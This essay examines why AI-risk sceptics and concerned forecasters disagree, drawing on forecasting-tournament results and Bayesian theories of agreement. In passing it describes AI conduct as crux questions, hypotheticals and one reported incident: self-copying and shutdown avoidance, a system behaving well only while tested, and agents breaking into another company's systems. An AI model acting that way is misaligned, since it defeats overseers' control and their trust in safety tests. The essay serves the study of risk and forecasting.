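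Rosenberg and colleagues grouped their findings under four possible explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations for the years before 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview beyond AI.

They found moderate evidence that the two groups understood each other's arguments. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the groups' answers matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that concerned participants thought nobody had solved the problem of controlling advanced AI and that competition would make developers careless. Sceptics were also much more likely than concerned participants to say that a small chance of an extreme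 outcome justifies caution, and to count this among the best arguments for concern.

Lack of exposure to the other side's arguments can no longer explain much of the gap. Opinions here barely moved after weeks of work, about as little as they did after a few minutes of reading in the survey of AI researchers described earlier. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

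Other adversarial collaborations suggest this outcome is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) reports on a survey of and interviews with 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had designed studies together and could see the results, whereas the participants in the AI project had to argue about events that had not happened.

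### Measuring what would change a mind

If the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030, they could wait and see who was right. The researchers therefore asked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on each of four, estimating how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

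The researchers scored each question in two ways. Its value of information is how much one person can expect the answer to change their belief. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer can be expected to change the difference between two people's beliefs.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of the value of information. A concerned person puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%. There is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030, which would lower the forecast to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two possible forecasts must equal the present one:

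$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

Someone whose average was above 25% would already expect to become more worried, and should raise the forecast now. The crux is informative because resolving it will move the forecast, by 18.8 points in one case and 4.7 in the other, even though the average stays the same.

The matching example for a sceptic starts at 1%. A worrying event with a 20% chance of happening would raise the forecast to 3.37%, and otherwise it would fall to 0.41%. The changes look tiny beside the concerned person's, but the sceptic had much less uncertainty to begin with. One standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability *p* is

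$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest when a person's forecast is 50% and falls to zero when they are certain. Learning the answer would remove on average about 5% of the concerned person's entropy and about 9% of the sceptic's. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. These figures fit the report's finding that, for at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as such an oracle.

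Learning whether a dramatic event happened can leave a forecast unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data repository describes a sceptic, under the alias Eve, who saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Eve put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the cyberattack question had no value of information for that forecast.

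The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Concerned participants would be less worried if years of progress passed without one. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

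That is a small reduction for the best of 33 questions, but a large one is hard to find because each person's possible future forecasts must average out to their present one. If both people give an event the same chance, and the concerned person will remain more worried whatever happens, the average future gap between them must equal the present gap. If they might change places, the average future gap would be larger. A question can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if they had one they would already disagree less.

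Similarly, a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that forecast above 1%. If they did, those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future forecasts above 0.1%.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power in harmful ways. Research that settled one group's doubts might therefore not change the other group's views. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which attract much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both. For each group, a highly informative question was whether its own members would change their minds. The researchers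 think this is probably because participants would take a change of view among people they trust as a sign of surprising news, though social pressure could also explain it.

These results don't rule out larger movements by 2030. The researchers scored each question separately and did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If the question was about an AI resisting being shut down, a worried person might imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a trivial case that met the definition. They could then accept the same answer but still disagree about what it meant.

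### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The disagreement shrank when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or reduce average well-being below 4 out of 10. The Wharton School's profile of one of the researchers, *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, includes the abstract of the 2025 journal version, which describes the gap as shrinking when the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

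This comparison changes the outcome as well as the date. The original question required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion. The researchers also asked about a broader outcome without changing the date, namely whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, several times higher than for existential catastrophe, but the other side's was 32%, so most of the agreement at a thousand years probably comes from the longer period.

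Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The researchers could not fully explain why the sceptics expected centuries to pass between the two events. Some sceptics said that AI would need physical abilities as well as intelligence, and listed many tasks that would still require people. A reader of the institute's summary also complained that the question was unclear, because AI could count as the main force even if people had freely chosen to follow its good advice.

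The sceptics also saw risks in AI, but they thought humanity would have longer to deal with them. Several called their own low forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. The difference in dates still affects what each group would do first. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2045 has to rely on safeguards that people can build within about two decades, whereas someone who expects it in 2450 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations.

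Some evidence also suggested that the groups differed in worldview. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to species that met a more intelligent one. The researchers drew this from what participants said about AI, and did not test whether the same people would divide the same way over another subject. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give them for others, which offers some indirect support. Personality may matter too. The sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody had measured the relevant personality traits.

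### How the early forecasts turned out

The tournament asked 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

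| Result that occurred | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the specialists' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between the two groups' views of AI progress. The Olympiad result was almost four times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. The true ratio is probably well below that, because the same improvements in language models produced all four results, so the questions weren't independent. The ratio also applies only to how well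 each group predicted AI's abilities.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, specialists more so than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The superforecasters tended to expect slow change, which made their forecasts more accurate on green technology but less accurate on AI.

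Over all 38 questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, which suited those rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

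The institute then checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-range questions held different views about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which would hide a modest correlation. For now, neither side can use its record in the tournament as a reason for the other to change its mind.

Superforecasters' earlier success doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large set, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to questions about 2100.

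The results also don't show whether being wrong changes anyone's mind, because participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, too early to capture their response to the Olympiad result. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to expect a small response, since progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux and the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century. A superforecaster could accept that their forecast for mathematics was ten years too late and still think extinction is improbable.

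More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### Who has moved since?

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, the institute first asked participants how much AI would matter by 2040, and it asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They answered on a ten-level scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

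According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both 2025 and 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters' average rose more. Superforecasters most often chose the level of credit cards as the most likely in 2025 and the level of electricity in 2026. The public's average barely changed, so both groups moved further from it.

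In 2026, the groups also agreed closely about dates. Experts and superforecasters each gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition was strict, requiring AGI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters had been more cautious than experts about AI progress in 2022, but as a group they now expected it slightly sooner. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

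However, most individuals moved little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. Group medians can also hide how much members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to the uncertainty each expert expressed and the rest to differences between experts.

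The panel's scale measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous, so a level 10 technology could be beneficial or catastrophic. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The panel's experts are also a broader group than the concerned participants of 2023, whom the researchers chose for their high forecasts of catastrophe. The survey therefore provides no evidence that superforecasters came to expect extinction, though it is good evidence that they came to expect more from AI.

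*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey about the danger itself. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, before taking questions. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

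Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
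|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their estimates. The discussion moved the audience as a whole towards the speaker's view, but it also left newcomers more worried than people who already knew the arguments.

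That is reasonable in Bayesian terms, because a person who has already considered an argument should not update again on hearing it repeated, though a newcomer may learn from it. This could also explain some of the lack of movement in the tournament, at least among the specialists. It is a weaker explanation for the sceptics of 2023, some of whom presumably met new material in their 80 hours.

The Harvard figures have serious limits. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% average from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used a similar question. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up to see whether the changes lasted. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the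 study.

None of these surveys covers the months after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The *AI 2027* team published new forecasts that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their expected dates for AI capable of replacing human programmers had become only slightly earlier, though they felt somewhat more confident in them. But a forecaster could keep the same date while becoming much more worried about what such AI might do.

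## When should new evidence make people agree?

After weeks of argument, most of the forecasters in the 2022 and 2023 exercises held views close to their original ones. They may still have reasoned well, because evidence brings reasonable people to agreement only under certain conditions, which disputes about catastrophic technologies often don't meet.

### People with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

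In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know both forecasts, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their forecasts and trust each other meet this condition.

Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange forecasts, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each makes four tosses, and one gets three heads while the other gets three tails. Their forecasts are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows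 how many tosses the other made, so each may give their own forecast more weight. The theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised forecasts, they will eventually agree.

The proof is short. Let *S* be the smallest set of possibilities that both people commonly know to contain the truth. One person's private information divides *S* into parts, and because their forecast *q*₁ for event *A* is common knowledge, they would give that same forecast in every part. The average over the whole of *S* is therefore also *q*₁. The other person's information divides *S* differently, but the same reasoning gives an average of *q*₂. Both averages are the probability of *A* given *S*, under a prior that the two people share, so

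$$q_1 = P(A \mid S) = q_2$$

Two people can agree on a forecast without having shared what they know. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example equivalent to a game with two fair coins. Each person sees one coin, and both forecast whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so exchanging forecasts teaches them nothing, although describing their coins would reveal the answer. In another of Liang's examples, a woman changes her forecast only after a man has repeated his, because he would have changed it if he had known something different. By the same logic, a sceptic whose forecast did not change after 80 hours of argument gave the concerned participants some evidence, provided that they trusted the sceptic's reasoning.

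The forecasters of 2023 knew each other's estimates and arguments, so the assumption of a shared prior is more likely to have failed. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. Both groups presumably knew that the world usually changes slowly and that some species had fared badly against a more intelligent one, so exchanging information could not remove their disagreement about how much weight each fact deserved.

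The theorem also assumes that each person trusts the other to update correctly. Aumann pointed out that people may respect an opponent's intelligence and still suspect the opponent of a systematic bias, such as a habit of ignoring unpleasant information. Someone who suspects this has less reason to treat the opponent's forecast as a summary of evidence.

### Enough data can overcome different priors

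If people start with different priors, a long enough series of observations may still bring them together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect in 1962, which Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, restate. Suppose two people, with probabilities *P* and *Q*, watch the same endless series, and *Q* gives no chance to anything that *P* considers impossible. Then *P*'s forecasts approach *Q*'s, with probability 1 by *Q*'s own reckoning. After *t* observations, the largest gap between their forecasts for any future event *E* tends to zero:

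$$\sup_{E}\,\bigl|P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) - Q(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\bigr| \to 0$$

If two people give some chance to all the same events, each can expect their forecasts to merge. The proof assumes that probabilities add up in the usual way even over infinitely many mutually exclusive events. Pomatto and colleagues show that without this assumption, two such people can disagree forever.

Forecasts can merge even if they start far apart. Forecasts of 20% and 0.12% are both above zero, so enough evidence would bring them together if the two people agreed on what each hypothesis predicts. But the merging theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and people may have to decide about a dangerous technology after only a handful of relevant observations. The theorem also covers only forecasts of future observations, and two people can expect the same observations while disagreeing about what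 they mean.

### Three clean tests

Suppose Ruth and Omar both think there is a 50% chance that a new system is dangerous. Both expect a safe system to pass a safety test with probability 0.95. Ruth thinks a dangerous system would pass with probability 0.2. Omar puts this at 0.9, perhaps because he thinks the system could recognise the test and behave well until it was over. The system then passes three independent tests. Because the prior is 50%, it cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving

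$$\text{Ruth: } \frac{0.2^3}{0.2^3 + 0.95^3} = \frac{0.008}{0.865} \approx 0.9\% \qquad \text{Omar: } \frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.95^3} = \frac{0.729}{1.586} \approx 46\%$$

| Tests passed | Ruth's forecast of danger | Omar's forecast of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 49% |
| 2 | 4% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 46% |

Ruth would probably approve the system and Omar would not, although they began with the same forecast, saw the same results and made no mistakes. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which assumes that people share a prior about everything uncertain, including how the tests work. Ruth and Omar began with different beliefs about the tests, so they do not meet that assumption.

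Ruth's confidence depends heavily on her being sure about the tests. If she allowed a 2% chance that dangerous systems pass as often as Omar thinks, she would end at 2.5%, almost three times her original figure. Her confidence also depends on the tests being independent. If a dangerous system that could pass one test could pass them all, the second and third passes would add almost no evidence, and she should stay near 17%.

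More testing would eventually persuade Omar if the system really was safe. He would need 85 passes in a row to lower his forecast to 1%, but even a safe system fails one test in 20, and a failure raises his forecast. With a typical mix of passes and failures, he would need about 275 tests.

If the system was dangerous and Omar was right about the tests, more results would make them disagree more. The system would pass about 90% of the time. Ruth has considered only pass rates of 95% and 20%, and since 90% is much closer to 95%, she would become more certain that the system was safe. Omar would become certain that it was dangerous. Their opinions fail Blackwell and Dubins' condition because Ruth gives no chance to a long-run pass rate of 90%, while Omar gives it 50%. Liang describes a general result, which Robert Berk proved in 1966, that a person who has ruled out the truth will become certain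 of whichever remaining hypothesis fits the data best.

### Slight doubts about how to read the evidence

Ruth could avoid this trap by giving every pass rate at least a small chance. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that people who do this can still disagree forever if they are even slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence.

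In their main example, a test returns a verdict of "dangerous" or "safe". One person is almost sure that 80% of its verdicts are correct, and another is almost sure that the figure is 75%, but each gives every other accuracy a tiny chance. After an endless run of tests, 80% of the verdicts are "dangerous". The person who expected 80% accuracy concludes that the system is dangerous. The other expected either 75% or 25% of the verdicts to be "dangerous", so 80% suggests to them that the test does not work as they thought. In this model, they consider such a test equally likely to be right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time, so they learn nothing from the verdicts and return to their prior. If the two started with probabilities of danger of 1/3 and 2/3, they would end at least 1/3 apart.

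Both people now expect 80% of future test results to be "dangerous", so their forecasts of those results have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins predicted. But they still disagree about the system. Each could have foreseen this disagreement, because each was almost certain that they would learn the truth and that the other would not.

Acemoglu and colleagues defend the general idea that a surprise, even a small one, could make someone abandon a test altogether. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty measurements or unusual local geology, so more of the same evidence can count for less. Whether small doubts have lasting effects depends on how quickly the probabilities a person assigns to results fall as those results move away from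 what they expected. In one standard case, disagreement can persist if the probabilities fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if they fall as fast as in a normal distribution.

The researchers also found that when doubts are small enough, two people's beliefs can stay very close for a long time before they separate. This finding is more relevant to disputes with little data, and more encouraging. But it applies to people who almost agree on how to read each result, and Ruth and Omar are far from agreeing on that.

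### Expecting the other side to come round

The rule behind the crux questions of 2023, that nobody can expect evidence to shift their own forecast on average, also holds for Ruth and Omar. Ruth gives the system a 57.5% chance of passing the first test, which would lower her forecast to 17.4%, and a 42.5% chance of failing, which would raise it to 94.1%. For Omar a pass is much more likely and either result would change less:

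$$\text{Ruth: } 0.575 \times 17.4\% + 0.425 \times 94.1\% \approx 50\%$$

$$\text{Omar: } 0.925 \times 48.6\% + 0.075 \times 66.7\% \approx 50\%$$

This rule does not apply to other people's forecasts. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that when two people have different priors but agree on how a test works, each should expect the result to bring the other closer to their own view. On a yes-or-no question, this holds without further conditions.

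Suppose a worried person puts the chance of danger at 80% and a sceptic puts it at 20%, and both accept Ruth's figures for the test. A pass would lower the sceptic's forecast to 5%, and a failure would raise it to 80%. The sceptic thinks a pass has a probability of 0.8, so the sceptic's average future forecast is still 20%. The worried person thinks a pass has a probability of only 0.35, and so expects the sceptic's average future forecast to be

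$$0.35 \times 5\% + 0.65 \times 80\% \approx 54\%$$

The sceptic similarly expects the worried person to fall from 80% to about 56%. Each expects the test to mostly support their own view, and, as Liang notes, only one of them can be right. Both can still support running the test, because both expect it to narrow their 60-percentage-point gap. Here either result would narrow it, since a pass would leave the worried person at about 46% and the sceptic at about 5%, and a failure would leave them at about 98% and 80%.

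People who disagree about how a test works may not both welcome it. Ruth and Omar both forecast 50% before the first test, but Omar expects the test to lower Ruth's forecast to 23% on average, because he thinks the system will probably pass and she will read too much into that. He might reasonably object to using the test to approve the system, and Ruth could see his objection as a refusal to face the evidence.

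Agranov and Detkova tested these ideas in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (2026), using experiments on factual statements, some politically charged. Participants learned another person's initial belief and the accuracy of that person's source of information, then predicted what the person would believe afterwards. When the two started with the same belief, participants expected no change on average. When they started with different beliefs, participants expected the other person to move towards them, as Kartik and colleagues predicted. But they expected an accurate source to move the person only slightly more than a poor one. Agranov and Detkova suggest that this expectation may discourage people from sharing information with opponents.

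Participants were also willing to revise beliefs they had put at 0% or 100%, which is impossible under Bayes' rule. So someone who calls a catastrophe impossible may still be open to evidence.

### Should people move towards an equally able opponent?

Someone who cannot trace a disagreement to missing information still has to decide how much weight to give the other person's opinion. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. A peer is someone who has the same evidence and is equally likely to judge it correctly.

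David Christensen and Adam Elga argue that people who disagree with an equally reliable judge should move towards that person's view. In Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. They have been right equally often in the past, so neither has grounds to assume that the other made the mistake, and each should become much less confident in their own answer. Under Elga's "equal weight view", a person should be as confident of being right as they would have been if they had known beforehand that such a disagreement would arise. Peers should have thought themselves no more likely to be right than each other. Elga argues that otherwise a person could decide that they were the better judge just by assuming that the other person was wrong each time they disagreed.

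Aumann's work offers some support for moving toward another person's forecast. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on the economics website Econlib, describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But a forecast may not reveal how much evidence the forecaster has, as in the example of the four coin tosses.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence and only one judges it correctly. If both move halfway toward the other's view, the one who was right has to move as far as the one who was wrong. Kelly thinks a peer's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, so the person who judged correctly may sometimes be justified in keeping their view. But the person who judged badly may feel just as sure, and Kelly's view gives neither of them an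 easy way to tell who judged correctly.

The two friends can compare their records on past bills, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and the short-range results of the 2022 tournament gave neither side reason to consider itself the better forecaster. Elga accepts that in disputes such as the one over abortion, people may disagree about so many related questions that they do not consider each other peers. The same may be true of AI. A sceptic may discount the concerned side's forecast because they think that side is wrong about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control, but those questions are part of the same dispute. Christensen thinks people should have independent grounds for discounting an opponent, and here neither side has many.

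Moving halfway is also ambiguous. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Converting both forecasts to odds and taking the square root of their product gives odds equivalent to a probability of about 1.7%. A precaution worth taking only if the risk exceeds 5% would be justified by the first average but not the second.

Kelly's view does not help much either. Standing firm makes sense if the evidence clearly supports one answer, but the evidence about extinction from AI is probably too thin to show that either 20% or 0.12% is the right response to it. Without a track record, people have less reason to move exactly halfway, but also less reason to be confident in their own figure. A sceptic in that position would probably find it hard to justify ignoring the other side's 20% altogether.

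### Results whose meaning both sides accept beforehand

A fair way to test an opinion is to name in advance an event that it makes improbable, then reject the opinion if the event happens. Pomatto and colleagues use this as their basic method. It works less well on experts who care more about their reputation than about the truth. If experts may state any opinion, one who knows nothing can choose forecasts at random in a way that is likely to pass any test that an honest, informed expert would expect to pass. Testers can prevent this by accepting only opinions that would come to agree with every compatible opinion as evidence accumulates. These proofs concern complete forecasts of an endless series of events, so they are weak evidence of how easily a real expert could bluff. But they do show that fair tests may need to limit what experts can claim.

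In a dispute like Ruth and Omar's, each side could write down before a test how probable each result would be if the system were dangerous and if it were safe. A result is useful if both sides give it similar likelihood ratios that are far from 1. A pass does not qualify, because Omar's ratio for it is close to 1. A failure is better, because it would make both more worried, but Ruth thinks it is 16 times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one, while Omar thinks it is only twice as probable. He would need four failures to raise his odds of danger by the same factor as one failure would raise hers.

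They could learn more by testing the test itself. Suppose researchers deliberately build five systems with the dangerous property and run the test on them. Ruth expects about one to pass, and Omar expects four or five. If exactly four pass, the result is about 51 times as probable on Omar's view as on Ruth's:

$$\frac{0.9^4 \times 0.1}{0.2^4 \times 0.8} \approx 51$$

If only one passes, the result favours Ruth by about 900 to 1. Either result would probably bring their forecasts much closer together, because they disagree only about how often dangerous systems pass. People who also have different priors would still disagree because of them.

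Ruth and Omar would first have to accept that the five systems resemble the kind they fear. Omar might object that a system built to be dangerous is easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident, or that the danger he fears will appear only in systems more capable than any that exist. Both objections are reasonable, but he should raise them before seeing the results. If he raised them only after four of the five had failed, Ruth could fairly suspect that he would have accepted the same experiment if it had supported his view.

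## What can be learned about a catastrophe that has not happened?

Researchers cannot stage a catastrophe to see how often one occurs, so usually all they have is a record in which it hasn't happened. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. Some people credit deterrence and others credit luck. The record alone is not enough to settle which explanation is right, but it does rule out some of the more extreme views.

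### How much 81 quiet years exclude

Suppose that nuclear war has the same chance of starting at every moment, at a rate of λ per year. The probability of *t* years without one is then

$$P(\text{no war in } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the catastrophe had a 3.7% chance of happening each year, the probability of 81 years without it would be about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. By the usual convention, the record therefore excludes rates above 3.7% at 95% confidence. After any clean record, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have never seen a particular disaster during an operation. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can exclude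 only risks above about 3% per operation.

A rate of 3.7% would mean a nuclear war every 27 years on average, and few people are that pessimistic. A more realistic dispute might be between rates of 1% and 0.1%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is

$$\frac{e^{-0.001 \times 81}}{e^{-0.01 \times 81}} = e^{0.729} \approx 2.1$$

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war roughly halve the odds of the higher rate. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one about a one-in-three chance. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the lower rate would take about 333 years without a nuclear war.

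The chance that the rate is below 3.7% depends on a prior, so the 95% limit should not be read as a 95% chance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when nothing has happened yet. If all yearly probabilities from 0 to 100% are considered equally likely at first, which is one standard prior, 81 clean years leave a 55% chance of at least one war in the next hundred. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, leaves 33%. Using the 3.7% limit as an estimate gives almost 98%, which may seem cautious but greatly exaggerates what the record supports. The paper recommends being candid rather than conservative, by putting everything known into the prior and keeping the whole range of uncertainty.

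All these figures assume a constant rate. If the rate varies, the record limits only the total risk over the period:

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_{81} \lesssim 3$$

Ten tense years at 10% each and 71 calm ones at 0.1% add up to about 1.07, well within the limit. The average would be 1.3% a year, which is much too low for the tense years and much too high for the calm ones. New weapons, new nuclear states and changes in warning systems also alter the rate, so the record of the 1960s may be of little use in estimating the risk in the 2030s. The problem is worse for AI. If AI systems become dangerous only above a level of ability that none has reached, the years so far without a catastrophe were equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so they should not change anyone's forecast.

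### Would anyone be here to see a different record?

Many people would probably survive a nuclear war and could record it, but human extinction would leave nobody to do so. Every human who checks will therefore find that extinction hasn't happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the historical record misleading about the worst disasters.

Imagine 100 planets, each with a 50% chance of a vast volcanic eruption in a given period. Intelligent life survives such an eruption one time in ten. About 50 planets escape the eruption and 5 survive it, so 55 have observers, and only 5 of those 55 find an eruption in their past. With *P* for the chance of an eruption and *Q* for the chance of surviving it,

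$$P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{observers}) = \frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The true probability is 5.5 times the share of observers who find an eruption. The discrepancy grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history cannot be trusted as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. They focused mainly on natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose rates scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, which would not have wiped out the observers.

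Thomas (2024) rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but points out that surviving for a long time is evidence of a low rate. Suppose a planet's records cover 11 periods and show one eruption, which life survived. The true chance of an eruption in each period might be 1/2, as in the example above, or 1/11, the same as the observed frequency.

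| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 280 to 1 for the lower rate |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 4 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues described. The effect is real, but the top row outweighs it, so the observed frequency is a good estimate when both rows are included.

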